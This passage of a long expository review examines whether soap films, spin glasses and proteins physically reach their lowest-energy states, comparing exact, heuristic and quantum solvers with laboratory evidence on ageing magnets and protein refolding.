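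The San Francisco program built the hydrophobic core first, and so does the later method of Rolf Backofen and Sebastian Will. For a given number of H beads, the energy depends only on how compactly they are packed. Backofen and Will therefore compute the most compact sets of lattice points, or cores, once and reuse them for every sequence. To fold a chain, a constraint solver tries to thread it through one of these cores so that every H lies on a core point and every P lies outside. After placing each bead, the solver deletes positions that have become impossible for the others, and it backtracks when a bead has no possible position left. If the chain fits none of the most compact cores, the solver tries slightly less compact ones, so the first fold it finds is a proven ground state.

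This method handles chains of more than a hundred beads on the cubic and face-centred cubic lattices, often within seconds, even though Berger and Leighton proved that threading a core is hard. Their proof uses chains with almost no freedom in how they fill the cube, whereas ordinary sequences with thousands of ground states have much more. The method has difficulty with sequences that fit none of the most compact cores, because the number of cores grows rapidly as they become less compact.

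The leading exact method for spin glasses is branch-and-cut. It first lets each bond be partly unsatisfied, by any amount from 0 to 1. The amounts around a frustrated loop must add up to at least 1, and similar rules hold for other loops. Minimising the energy under these rules is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly, and the result is a lower limit on the true minimum energy. There are exponentially many loops, but the solver adds only the rules that its current solution breaks. If some bonds are still fractional when no more rules help, it picks a pair of spins and considers two cases separately, one where the spins are equal and one where they are opposite. It discards any case whose lower limit is above the energy of a state it has already found.

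On a flat lattice without a field, which is an easy case, the loop rules alone give the exact answer without branching. In three dimensions the solver has to branch, and its running time has no useful guarantee. Even so, Matteo Palassini, Frauke Liers and colleagues used branch-and-cut in 2003 to find exact ground states of cubes with up to 12 × 12 × 12 spins. The layer-by-layer method would have to store $2^{144}$ patterns for a cube of that size. In 2022, Jonas Charfreitag and colleagues published McSparse, a solver with an improved search for broken loop rules. Daniel Rehfeldt, Thorsten Koch and Yuji Shinano reported a faster program in 2023.

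Size is a much smaller obstacle for model proteins than for magnets, because a chain of a hundred beads is as long as many real proteins, while a cube of 1,728 spins is tiny compared with a laboratory sample. The more serious problem with an exact HP fold is that the model leaves out most of the chemistry.

### A learned heuristic for spin glasses

Heuristics are faster than exact methods but don't prove that their solutions are optimal. Simulated annealing, the most familiar heuristic, proposes random spin flips while slowly lowering an artificial temperature. It always accepts a flip that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises the energy with a probability that shrinks as the temperature falls.

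In 2023 Changjun Fan and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that a neural network reached lower energies in random magnets than simulated annealing or parallel tempering, a related method that runs copies of the system at several temperatures and swaps them. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on small magnets, rewarding it for flips that lowered the energy, and then applied it to larger ones in two, three and four dimensions.

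Stefan Boettcher replied in the same journal that the advantage was marginal for small magnets and irrelevant for large ones. Boettcher compared the network's average energies with decades-old estimates of the true ground-state energy and found errors of around 1% in the larger samples. Fan and colleagues had suggested using their method to measure a spin glass's stiffness, which is how much its ground-state energy changes when its boundary conditions change. In a cube of 1,000 spins with normally distributed couplings, the total energy is about −1,700 and the change is only a few units. A 1% error would be about 17 units, much larger than the change being measured.

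Boettcher's objection is convincing for that use, and the comparison with old data is a fairer test than beating two general-purpose methods whose running time was limited. But the objection doesn't show that learning is no help, because by Boettcher's own account the network improved on simulated annealing and parallel tempering.

### Lattice proteins on quantum hardware

A quantum annealer works on the same problem with qubits. It starts with a system whose ground state is easy to prepare and gradually changes the couplings into those of the spin glass. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they stay in the ground state throughout. The smaller the energy gap between the ground state and the next state, the slower the change must be, and this gap can become exponentially small.

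To use an annealer for folding, researchers translate the chain into a spin glass. In *Folding lattice proteins confined on minimal grids using a quantum-inspired encoding*, Irbäck, Knuthson and Mohanty (2025) used one bit to record whether a given residue occupies a given lattice point. Extra energy terms penalise states in which a residue is missing or duplicated, two residues share a point, or consecutive residues are not on adjacent points. They took six sequences of 48 residues, with all twenty amino acids, and confined each to a box of 4 × 4 × 3 points, which it fills completely.

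The box allows 134,131,827,475 distinct shapes, few enough to list, so Irbäck and colleagues knew the right answers when they tested three faster methods. These included a hybrid solver from D-Wave, in which ordinary computers do the main search and send parts of the problem to a quantum annealer, and Gurobi, a commercial program that combines branch-and-bound with cutting planes.

| Method | Success | Time |
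|---|---|---|
| Listing every shape | All six sequences | 17 hours on 512 processor cores, for all six |
| D-Wave hybrid solver | 100 runs out of 100 for each sequence | 6 to 22 seconds a run |
| Simulated annealing | 100% of runs for three sequences, 87–98% for the others | About 35 minutes a run on one processor thread |
| Gurobi | None | Up to 20 minutes a run on five threads |

Gurobi failed because the chain had to stay connected. Without that requirement, the residues behave like a gas of separate particles, and Gurobi found the minimum easily.

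The experiment does not measure how much of the hybrid solver's impressive speed came from the quantum processor, because it compared the solver with a single thread of a desktop computer. The instances were also favourable, because earlier researchers had designed all six sequences to fold into a chosen structure. The sequences therefore resemble evolved proteins more than random chains.

Three of the sequences fold into a simple structure and three into a more complex one. In earlier simulations of a moving chain, the simple structure formed faster. Simulated annealing, however, did slightly worse on the three sequences with the simple structure. It can pass through states in which the chain is broken or two residues overlap, so the sequences it solves easily are not necessarily the ones that fold easily as molecules.

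Annealers on their own have achieved much less. Scheiber, Heller and Giebel (2026), in *Exploring Quantum Annealing for Coarse-Grained Protein Folding*, fitted chains of up to 18 residues onto current hardware but could not solve the longest ones. Each qubit connects to only a few others, so representing one bit of the problem often takes several linked qubits, and this embedding uses up the available qubits. They saw a possible advantage over simulated annealing in how solution time grew with size, but only when simulated annealing also had to solve the embedded problem, which an ordinary computer does not need to do. They also found that one published encoding gives impossible shapes the lowest energy for chains of more than ten residues.

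Scheiber and colleagues cite an earlier study by Carlos Outeiral and colleagues, which covered only chains short enough to simulate. In that study, the energy gap shrank exponentially with chain length in the worst cases but only polynomially on average. If the average trend held for longer chains, a perfect annealer could fold typical sequences efficiently.

Gate-based quantum computers are even further behind. Gellersen and colleagues designed a circuit that avoids most invalid shapes, so it needs no penalties for them, and simulated it on an ordinary computer for HP chains of four and six beads. By optimising small parts of the problem in turn, with at most 26 qubits at a time, they found the ground states of chains of up to 14 beads, whereas exhaustive listing reaches 30. Their success rate dropped as chains got longer.

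### D-Wave's claim about spin-glass dynamics

D-Wave's strongest claim is about a different task, simulating how a quantum spin glass changes over time. In March 2025 Andrew King and colleagues at the company reported in *Science* that their annealer had simulated these changes in cases that ordinary computers could not. They changed the couplings and fields of the qubits within nanoseconds and then measured how strongly pairs of spins were correlated. For small spin glasses, the results agreed closely with direct solutions of the quantum equations.

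To estimate the computing resources needed for larger samples, D-Wave used a standard classical method that stores the entanglement between two halves of the system. Entanglement grew with the area of the surface between the halves, so the resources needed grew exponentially with that area. D-Wave estimated that one of the world's fastest supercomputers would need almost a million years for the hardest cases.

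That estimate depends on the classical method used to make it, and two groups challenged it the same month. Joseph Tindall and colleagues used tensor networks that follow the geometry of the lattice instead of arranging all the spins in a line. For several two- and three-dimensional lattices, they matched or improved on the annealer's accuracy with modest computing resources. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo described the quantum state by a formula with adjustable pair correlations. They simulated three-dimensional samples of up to 128 spins, using computing resources that grew only polynomially.

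King and colleagues replied that Tindall and colleagues had not tested the largest three-dimensional samples, the longest runs, the most highly connected arrangement of qubits or some of the more complicated measurements. They accepted that the new methods were a real advance and in some cases had lower errors than the annealer. The claim therefore stands only for a smaller range of cases, which are hard to check independently because no one can solve them directly. An improved classical method could shrink the range again, as has happened with earlier claims of quantum advantage.

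Even if the claim holds up, it does not mean that the annealer can find ground states that ordinary computers can't. The experiments stopped after nanoseconds, long before the magnets could settle, and tested whether the machine reproduced the resulting correlations, not whether it reached the lowest energy.

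## Whether soap films, magnets and proteins reach their lowest energy

Soap films and cooling magnets lose energy as they settle, so they move toward low-energy states without the programming that engineered annealers need. If such systems always reached their lowest energy quickly, they would solve NP-hard problems. Laboratory experiments measure how close they come to that minimum.

### Soap films between glass plates

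When two parallel glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water and pulled out, a film stretches between the plates and joins the pegs. Surface tension makes the film's energy proportional to its area. Because the plates are a fixed distance apart, the energy is also proportional to the film's total length as seen through the glass. The lowest-energy film that joins all the pegs therefore traces a Steiner tree, the shortest network connecting them when extra junctions are allowed, and finding this tree is NP-hard.

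Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, argued that a soap film quickly finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, called a Steiner tree. Building the apparatus takes a number of steps proportional to the number of pegs, and dipping and withdrawing it takes two more. A soap film is an everyday object with no exotic physics, so in their view a computer must be able to simulate it in polynomial time. The computer could then find Steiner trees just as efficiently, which would make P equal to NP. To cover any number of pegs, they argued by a kind of induction that whatever physical principles produce the shortest network for $n$ pegs should also produce it for $n+1$.

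The argument's count of steps leaves out the time the soap film takes to settle, where any difficulty would show up. The induction assumes what it is supposed to prove. The source cited for the claim that the film forms the shortest network is a paper on single-electron logic circuits.

A soap film responds only to local forces. Wherever three sheets meet, surface tension pulls them to angles of 120°, and once every junction has these angles, no small movement can shorten the film. Even with only four pegs, the film can get stuck in a network that isn't the shortest. If the pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 1.2 units long and 1 unit wide, two networks have 120° angles at every junction. One has a middle segment that runs lengthways and a total length of 2.93 units. The other has a middle segment that runs across and a total length of 3.08. To get from the longer network to the shorter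 one, the film would have to shrink its middle segment to nothing and form a cross at least 3.12 units long, which surface tension opposes. Aaronson compares the film to a rock that stays in a mountain crevice even though it could reach a lower place by rolling up first and then down.

Aaronson tried the experiment after someone in an online discussion offered to bet that nobody could cite one in which a soap film failed to reach the global minimum. He set thin copper rods between two glass plates and tested arrangements of 3 to 7 rods from a library of standard problems. With 3 or 4 rods the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more rods it did so less often. Dipping the same arrangement again could produce an entirely different network. Some films failed to connect all the rods. Others started in a poor configuration and slowly improved, which could take around ten seconds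 even with 4 or 5 rods.

The test was informal, without counts of successes and failures, and badly placed rods could explain some of the failures. Bad placement less easily explains the triangular bubbles that Aaronson also saw, which no Steiner tree contains.

Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008), in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, used a more controlled arrangement of six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. If neighbouring pins are one unit apart, the shortest network follows five of the six sides and has length 5. With pins 0.32 mm thick, films also settled at lengths of about 5.20 and 5.29. With pins 0.80 mm thick, the most common film had a length of 5.36, 7% above the minimum. The way the experimenters pulled the plates out of the solution affected which film formed.

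Thick pins create extra stable positions for the film, which partly explains the 5.36 result. The two longer films on the thinnest pins, however, are local minima of the mathematical problem itself. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) similarly reports that the method works for fewer than about five points and fails for ten or more.

Some people objected to Aaronson that soap films might still solve the problem "in principle". He answered that if "in principle" means according to the equations of classical physics, the claim is false, because those equations allow a film to get stuck, just as they allow a rock to.

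Istrail and Lam criticised the argument that nature must solve NP-hard problems quickly because proteins fold quickly. The soap-film argument is similar but fails for a different reason. Its model is accurate, since a film's energy is nearly proportional to its length, but films do not reliably reach the minimum. The protein argument fails because natural sequences, which often do fold quickly, are not the ones that appear in the hardness proofs. In both cases people have watched only small or favourable instances, such as the four-peg soap-film problem, which is easy to solve with a ruler.

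People make the same kind of mistake about other devices. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) examined claims that analogue, optical, chemical and other unusual computers can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It found that the claims all rely on some resource that physics does not supply. For instance, an analogue machine may save time only by measuring a quantity with a precision that must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

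### Spin glasses that go on ageing

A soap film at least comes to rest. A spin glass keeps changing for as long as anyone has watched one.

The classic spin glass is copper with a few per cent of manganese. The manganese atoms carry the spins and sit at random places in the copper. As the distance between two atoms grows, their interaction alternates between favouring spins that point the same way and spins that point opposite ways. Below a freezing temperature, about 30 kelvin for 6% manganese, the spins lock into a disordered pattern.

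In 1983 Leif Lundgren, Per Nordblad and colleagues in Uppsala cooled such an alloy below its freezing temperature, waited, and then switched on a weak magnetic field. The sample slowly became magnetised. On a logarithmic scale of time, the magnetisation grew fastest after a period about equal to the wait. After a wait of 1,000 seconds, for example, it grew fastest about 1,000 seconds after the field was switched on. Physicists call this effect ageing. The properties of a system in equilibrium do not change with time, so the effect of the wait shows that the sample had not reached equilibrium.

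Cooling an aged spin glass further can hide the effects of ageing, and warming it can bring them back. In 1998 Eric Vincent, Nordblad and colleagues studied a chromium compound that freezes at 16.7 kelvin, measuring how strongly its spins absorbed energy from a slowly oscillating field. When they paused the cooling at 12 kelvin for seven hours, the absorption steadily fell as the sample aged. When they resumed cooling, it rose back to the level of a sample cooled without a pause, an effect known as rejuvenation. They then warmed the sample without stopping and saw a second effect, known as memory, in which the absorption dipped near 12 kelvin as if the spins had returned to where they left off.

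Seven hours of settling at 12 kelvin therefore had no visible benefit at lower temperatures. One explanation is that the spin patterns favoured at two temperatures differ over large distances, so a sample has to start rearranging again when it is cooled. Only small groups of spins can move at the lower temperature, so the larger pattern from 12 kelvin stays nearly intact.

Reproducing these effects convincingly in a simulation took more than twenty years. The Janus Collaboration, a group of mostly Spanish and Italian physicists, builds special-purpose computers for spin glasses. In 2008 its first machine simulated a cube of 80 × 80 × 80 spins for $10^{11}$ steps, equivalent to about a tenth of a second in a real magnet. In 2023 the group reported in *Nature Physics* that its successor, Janus II, had reproduced both rejuvenation and memory. The group found that at least three different lengths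 govern these effects, whereas most theories had used one. In 2024 Freedberg and colleagues measured how memory fades in a single crystal of copper with 8% manganese and found that the loss depended on how far new order had spread at the lower temperature.

Experimenters can estimate how far order spreads by applying a magnetic field during the ageing experiment. The field speeds up the response more when more spins have to move together, so the size of the speed-up gives the number of spins in a correlated region. In 2019 Qiang Zhai, Raymond Orbach and colleagues found regions about 150 nanometres across in a copper–manganese crystal after waits of hours, the largest that anyone had measured in a glassy material. That is roughly 250 times the average distance between neighbouring manganese atoms.

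In such measurements, the width of these regions grows roughly as the tenth root of the waiting time, or more slowly still, so doubling the width takes at least a thousand times as long. If a region takes an hour to reach a certain size, it needs about six weeks to double and over a century to double again. For order to spread from 150 nanometres to the whole of a crystal one millimetre wide, the wait would have to be at least $10^{38}$ times longer. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but the true wait is unlikely to be shorter, since Janus II simulations show that growth slows further as the regions get larger. The simulated rate agrees with the measured one after a mild extrapolation to laboratory sizes.

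The magnet's energy may still come close to the minimum. Suppose a cubic lattice consisted of boxes 250 spins wide, each in its own ground state. By the same argument that bounds the error of the box algorithm, the energy per spin would be at most $6J/250$, or $0.024J$, above the minimum. A real sample also has heat, so this is only an illustration of how a magnet could lose almost all the energy it can lose and still have the wrong arrangement over long distances.

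The hardness of finding a spin glass's ground state is consistent with how these magnets behave, because they don't reach their ground states. But slow ageing doesn't show that a problem is NP-hard, because flipping spins a few at a time is a poor way to search whether or not a better one exists. In 1994, Heiko Rieger and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional spin glass and found that it ages too, even though a matching algorithm finds the ground state of such a magnet in polynomial time.

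### Native states that are not the lowest

Unlike a spin glass, a protein usually folds into one particular shape. The open question is whether that shape has the lowest free energy, as Anfinsen hypothesized, or is only the one the chain can reach.

The clearest exception is alpha-lytic protease, an enzyme that a soil bacterium secretes to digest other proteins. *Unfolding Simulations Reveal the Mechanism of Extreme Unfolding Cooperativity* (Salimi, Ho and Agard, 2010) reports that half of the native molecules unfold in about a year, while it would take about 1,800 years for half of the unfolded ones to fold. At equilibrium, only about one molecule in 1,800 would be native. The native state's free energy at room temperature is therefore higher than the unfolded state's by $RT\ln 1800$, or about 4 kcal/mol, where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature.

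The bacterium overcomes the barrier by making the enzyme with an extra length of chain at the front, called the pro region. This speeds up folding by nine orders of magnitude, which brings the half-time down to about a minute. The finished enzyme then digests the pro region but rarely unfolds, because a barrier still separates the native state from the unfolded ones. *Unfolded conformations of alpha-lytic protease are more stable than its native state* (1998) reports that without the pro region, the chain settles into an inactive, partly folded state.

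Being trapped helps protect alpha-lytic protease from other enzymes. Trypsin, a related animal enzyme whose native state is thermodynamically stable, unfolds at a similar rate but breaks down up to 100 times faster among digestive enzymes. Parts of trypsin occasionally unfold and other enzymes cut them, whereas alpha-lytic protease hardly ever unfolds partially. Evolution seems to have favored a higher barrier to unfolding even though it left the folded enzyme at a higher energy.

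When a high barrier separates the native state from a partly folded one, either state can be lower in energy, and only measuring the energies can show which. *Conserved Prosegment Residues Stabilize a Late-Stage Folding Transition State of Pepsin* compares several enzymes that fold with the help of such an extra length of chain. For alpha-lytic protease, the partly folded state is 4 kcal/mol more stable than the native one, which agrees with the estimate from the half-lives. For SGPB, a similar bacterial enzyme, the partly folded state is 0.8 kcal/mol less stable than the native one.

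Serpins, a family of proteins that block digestive enzymes, have a high-energy native state and use the stored energy to disable these enzymes. Antitrypsin, for example, is a serpin that protects the lungs. It has an exposed loop that serves as bait. When an enzyme cuts the loop, the loop snaps into the body of the serpin, releasing the stored energy and dragging the enzyme to the opposite end, which crushes the enzyme out of shape.

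The serpin PAI-1, which helps control the breakdown of blood clots, shows directly that a protein can fold into a form that is not its most stable. It loses its activity within an hour or two at body temperature, because its loop slips into the body of the protein without being cut. This inactive form is chemically the same as the active one but more stable. In 1985 Hekman and Loskutoff found that denaturants can reactivate it. The denaturants unfold the chain, which then refolds into the active form. The unfolded chain folds to the same state each time, as in Anfinsen's ribonuclease experiment, but here that state is not the energy minimum.

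### Amyloid and other aggregates

Many proteins can also form amyloid, long fibrils in which many chains stack side by side. Amyloid is best known from Alzheimer's disease. In prion diseases, a misfolded version of the prion protein converts normal copies to its own shape. In 2001 Ilia Baskakov, Stanley Prusiner and colleagues found that part of the mouse prion protein quickly folds into its normal shape in a test tube, even though an aggregated form with a different structure is more stable. They concluded that kinetics determines which shape forms.

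In 2011, Andrew Baldwin, Christopher Dobson and colleagues reported measurements of the stability of amyloid fibrils made from a series of proteins. They concluded that amyloid is probably the most stable form a protein can take, even in conditions like those inside the body. If so, the proteins in living things are mostly in metastable states, and high energy barriers keep them from turning into fibrils.

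*Kinetic trapping of folded proteins relative to aggregates* extends the idea to aggregates that are not amyloid. Its main example is apomyoglobin, muscle's oxygen-storing protein with its iron-containing group removed. At room temperature and without denaturant, the folded protein is trapped relative to at least two kinds of soluble aggregate. An analysis of *E. coli* suggests that most of its soluble proteins are also trapped in this sense.

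The hypothesis that native states are global minima conflicts with these results only if the comparison includes states made of many chains. Whether a fibril is the lower state then depends on concentration, because each tenfold dilution reduces the free-energy advantage of joining a fibril by $RT\ln 10$, or about 1.4 kcal/mol at body temperature. A sufficiently dilute solution therefore favours separate chains. The hardness proofs concern the shapes of a single chain, and amyloid is weak evidence about whether a lone chain finds its own minimum. Alpha-lytic protease and PAI-1 are better evidence, because their lower-energy states involve only one chain.

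### How many proteins can refold

Individual exceptions don't show how common exceptions are. Fried, To and colleagues (2021), in *Nonrefoldability is Pervasive Across the E. coli Proteome*, point out that folding research has mostly dealt with small proteins that refold readily. Stephen Fried's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University therefore unfolds the proteins of a whole bacterium together. In that first study, the laboratory estimated that about a third of *E. coli*'s soluble proteins can't fully refold.

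*A proteome-wide map of chaperone-assisted protein refolding in a cytosol-like milieu* (To, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger experiment. The researchers left *E. coli* proteins overnight in a concentrated denaturant, then diluted them a hundredfold in a liquid containing the cell's salts and small molecules. After five minutes they added an enzyme that cuts a chain wherever it is exposed or flexible. They identified the fragments with a mass spectrometer and compared them with fragments from proteins that had never unfolded. They classed a protein as not having refolded if the quantities of at least two of its fragments differed clearly between the two samples.

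By this test, 60% of 1,080 proteins refolded on their own. Most of the rest misfolded but stayed dissolved and did not clump together. The researchers repeated the experiment with chaperones, proteins that help others fold. With GroEL, a barrel-shaped chaperone with a separate lid, 85% refolded. With DnaK and its two helpers, 79% did.

The percentages depend on how much difference one is willing to tolerate. To and colleagues also give the results for a stricter and a more lenient rule:

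| Differing fragments that count as a failure to refold | Refolded alone | Refolded with GroEL |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 68% |
| Two or more | 60% | 85% |
| Three or more | 71% | 92% |

Under any of these rules, at least 29% of the proteins fail to refold without help, and GroEL rescues many of them. Time alone would not have rescued them in this experiment. The share that refolded unaided rose from 52% after one minute to 60% after five, but fell slightly by two hours, as some proteins broke down or aggregated. A protein that needs days to refold would still count as a failure.

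Small domains with simple shapes refolded best. Without chaperones, three-helix bundles refolded 84% of the time, but only 3 of 14 domains refolded among those with a complicated fold found in some enzymes that prepare amino acids for protein synthesis. With the chaperone GroEL, 10 of 13 domains with that fold refolded.

GroEL and DnaK have very different structures, yet they mostly rescue the same proteins. To and colleagues infer that both work largely by using chemical energy to unfold misfolded chains, which can then refold. Computer searches that get stuck in local minima are often restarted in the same way. This method requires no information about the correct shape. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 5%, sixty attempts leave fewer than 5% of the chains misfolded. But if that probability were exponentially small, as one would expect for a long chain with many deep traps,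 no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

### Folding while the chain is still growing

To and colleagues could assess 786 proteins with both chaperones, and 105 of these refolded with neither. Yadav, Demiralp and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, reanalysed the data with stricter statistics in *Chaperone dependency during biogenesis does not correlate with chaperone dependency during refolding* and found that 95 of 678 proteins refolded with neither. The cell must have some way of folding these proteins, since it contains them in their native forms.

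One of them is phosphoglycerate kinase, or PGK, an enzyme that helps break down sugar. Yadav and colleagues extracted it from bacteria that lacked either trigger factor, a chaperone that binds new protein chains as the ribosome makes them, or DnaK and its partner DnaJ. In each case the enzyme had the same activity, optical spectrum and melting temperature as normal PGK. It also worked when they made it outside cells from purified components without chaperones. So PGK folds unaided as the ribosome makes it, but once fully unfolded it can't refold even with chaperones.

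The likely reason is that a ribosome releases a chain one end first, so the part that has emerged can fold before the rest exists to interfere with it. A chain in denaturant starts with its whole length free, so distant parts can meet in the wrong order. The hardness proofs do not cover these folding routes because they concern only the energies of finished shapes.

Chaperones still matter inside cells. When Yadav and colleagues deleted DnaK and DnaJ from bacteria growing at 30°C, 28% of the proteins they could assess had an altered structure, although deleting trigger factor affected only 3%. But most of the proteins that needed DnaK in the cell were not among those that needed it to refold in a test tube. Only 64 of the 525 proteins in the two groups combined were in both. Bushman and Truman (2025), in *From denaturant to ribosome*, comment that much of the accepted knowledge about chaperones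 comes from experiments on fully unfolded proteins.

Cells also need chaperones to stop proteins from sticking together. *In vivo client proteins of the chaperonin GroEL-GroES* describes an experiment in which researchers made 3,173 *E. coli* proteins in a cell-free system without chaperones, and about a third of them aggregated. Adding chaperones reduced the aggregation. Misfolding, unlike aggregation, can happen to a single molecule on its own, and it bears more directly on whether a chain finds its energy minimum.

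### Loops that close too early

Simulations suggest one reason some chains get stuck for so long. In 71% of *E. coli*'s globular proteins, contacts between residues hold part of the chain in a closed loop, and another part of the chain passes through it. This structure is called a non-covalent lasso entanglement. If the loop closes before the other part has gone through, the chain has to undo correct contacts before it can finish folding.

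Sitarik, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *A widespread protein misfolding mechanism is differentially rescued by chaperones*, looked for signs of this in the refolding data from Fried's laboratory. Among 345 proteins with known structures, those with a native entanglement had about three times the odds of misfolding, after adjusting for length and composition. Tripling the odds would raise a 50% chance of misfolding to 75%. Within the entangled proteins, the entangled regions were more likely than other regions to be misfolded.

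On average, GroEL and DnaK did not remove this bias. They did better with essential proteins, those the bacterium can't live without, though for DnaK the result fell just short of statistical significance. The loops of essential proteins tend to have weaker closing contacts, which may make them easier for a chaperone to reopen. When the study appeared in *Nature Communications*, Penn State, where Sitarik and colleagues work, said that essential proteins may have evolved to allow this rescue.

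The statistics show where proteins misfold but not what shapes they take, and the evidence for those shapes comes mainly from simulations. *Universal protein misfolding intermediates can bypass the proteostasis network* simulated 122 *E. coli* proteins 50 times each. Of these, 80 ended up misfolded in at least one run, and 9 did so in every run. The runs covered much less time than proteins have in a cell, so some of the chains might have folded correctly later.

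*Non-native entanglement protein misfolding observed in all-atom simulations* adds a laboratory test on one enzyme, IspE. An hour after refolding began, IspE still differed from its native form at 13 of the sites where a protein-cutting enzyme could cut it. *How soluble misfolded proteins bypass chaperones at the molecular level* reviews twenty earlier papers and finds that misfolded proteins that stay dissolved can escape several kinds of chaperone. None of this work has produced a detailed image of an entangled misfolded protein, partly because the misfolded molecules in a sample differ from one another.

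A threaded loop traps a protein in a way that counting contacts would miss. The misfolded chain can have almost all its native contacts, and so nearly the native energy, but still have to unfold a long way to correct the last few. The protein's energy landscape may slope towards the native state nearly everywhere and still have a deep side valley close to the bottom.

### Reversible folding and the unknown minimum

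Most proteins in these experiments did refold without help. *Proteins with cognition-associated structural changes in a rat model of aging*, also from Fried's laboratory, reports that 76% of yeast proteins and 72% of proteins from the hippocampus of young rats had refolded after five minutes, compared with 60% for *E. coli*. Many small proteins on their own unfold and refold repeatedly as the temperature or the amount of denaturant changes. Anfinsen's hypothesis predicts this behavior, and this behavior would be hard to explain if native states were usually accidents of history.

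*Peptides before and during the nucleotide world* draws the stronger conclusion that reversible refolding shows the native state to be both accessible and the global minimum. Reversible refolding does show that the native state is accessible and that it has a lower free energy than the unfolded chain and every other state the chain visits during the experiment. It does not show that the native state is the global minimum, because a chain could move freely between its unfolded and native states without ever crossing the barrier to a still lower state. PAI-1 would appear to be such a protein if it were observed for only a few minutes.

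*Is Protein Folding a Thermodynamically Unfavorable, Active, Energy-Dependent Process?* argues that even this evidence is thin, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts to refold a protein. The criticism is fair, but Fried's experiments partly answer it. They include whatever proteins the bacterium contains, and the successes extend well beyond a few favourites.

A protein can fail to refold even if its native state has the lowest energy. PGK, for example, gets stuck in misfolded states after unfolding, but those states could all have higher energy than the native one. To and colleagues suggest that some proteins that fail to refold are trapped in their native states, as alpha-lytic protease is. Their method compares structures, not energies, so it can't show whether a native state has the lowest energy but is hard to reach, or has a higher energy but is hard to leave.

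Nobody knows the minimum energy of any real protein, so nobody can confirm that a protein's native state reaches it. The discovery of one lower state showed that the native form of alpha-lytic protease is not the minimum. Proving that a native state is the minimum would require ruling out every other shape the chain could take, with an energy function accurate to a few kcal/mol. Exact solvers can rule out the alternatives for model chains, and in the 1995 blind test of HP chains, the true minimum was usually lower in energy than the shape the designers had intended.

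## Predicting what a molecule does, compared with finding its minimum

Predicting what a protein does is a different problem from finding its minimum-energy shape. The protein PAI-1 folds into its active form even though a more stable form exists, so a program that found the minimum would give the wrong shape for a newly folded molecule. The phrase "protein folding problem" can refer to at least four tasks, which differ in difficulty.

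| Task | Typical question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Which shape of this chain has the lowest energy? | NP-hard in many models |
| Prediction | What shape will this chain have one second from now? | Polynomial in the number of particles and the duration, at least on a quantum computer |
| Design | Which sequence folds into this shape? | NP-hard in common formulations, but the designer can choose easy cases |
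| Inference | What starting conditions led to this state? | Sometimes hard even when the process is easy to run forwards |

Nearly all the hardness proofs for proteins, magnets and crystals concern minimisation. Prediction can be much easier, as it is in *oritatami*, a simple model of RNA that folds while the cell is still making it. The model chain grows one bead at a time on a triangular lattice, and only the newest few beads can move. They settle wherever they form the most bonds. If three beads can move, a computer has to compare at most $6^3=216$ placements for each new bead, or 216,000 for a chain of 1,000 beads. This gives the shape that the model chain takes, even if some other shape has more bonds.

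### The simulation argument

If a computer can simulate a process of $n$ particles over a time $t$ in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $n$ and $t$, it can predict the outcome without finding any minimum.

If predicting the outcome were NP-hard even for processes that finish in time polynomial in $n$, simulating those processes would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. If no computer can do that, predicting the outcome of such a process is not NP-hard.

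Predicting what a soap film on five rods will do means following it until it settles, which can take around ten seconds. If the film gets stuck in a network that isn't the shortest, that network is the correct prediction. The argument does not show that slow processes can be predicted quickly. A spin glass may need an exponentially long time to reach its ground state, and a step-by-step simulation would need just as long.

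The claim that computers can simulate nature efficiently is a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis. Broersma and colleagues quote a 1986 formulation by Vergis and others, in which a digital computer can simulate any finite analogue computer in time polynomial in the resources the analogue computer uses. Quantum computers seem to violate this, because they can factorise large numbers exponentially faster than the best known methods for ordinary computers. The revised thesis is therefore that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical process.

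Under the revised thesis, the simulation argument depends not only on P ≠ NP but also on quantum computers being unable to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson noted that nobody knows whether a fast quantum algorithm for these problems would imply P = NP, so P and NP could differ and the argument could still fail. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats a new physical theory as implausible if it would allow any physical procedure to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

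Aaronson also stated the principle without referring to polynomial time. In this version, no physical procedure can decide in general, with a probability of at least 2/3 and within $10^{80}$ seconds, whether a network of $10^8$ nodes contains a clique of $10^7$ nodes. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't cast doubt on this version, because they offer no advantage at such sizes.

### Simulating molecules on a quantum computer

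For chemistry, the efficient simulation is an explicit algorithm. *Polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the simulation of chemical dynamics* (2008) showed how a quantum computer could follow all the electrons and nuclei in a reaction, with a cost that grows as the square of their number. Eklund, Tikku and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer*, covered every stage from preparing the starting state to measuring the result, with a limit on the total error. For $\eta$ particles, a duration $t$ and a permitted error $\epsilon$, the number of operations grows roughly as

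$$\frac{\eta^3t}{\epsilon^{4/3}}+\frac{\eta^2t}{\epsilon^{5/3}}.$$

Doubling the simulated duration doubles the amount of computation, and doubling the number of particles multiplies it by at most eight. On ordinary computers, all fully quantum methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

A polynomial number of operations can still be enormous. Eklund and colleagues estimate that calculating how often light splits a small atmospheric molecule would require 3,000 to 8,000 error-corrected qubits and $10^{13}$ to $10^{16}$ operations. A protein and the water around it might have a thousand times as many particles and take ten million times as long to fold. If the first term in the formula dominates, the number of operations grows by a factor of $10^9\times10^7=10^{16}$, to at least $10^{29}$. A computer performing a billion operations a second would need about three trillion years.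 Laboratory work is at a much earlier stage. *Experimental Quantum Simulation of Chemical Dynamics* (2024) reports the first quantum simulations of this kind, which covered three molecules and used the vibrations of trapped ions as well as qubits.

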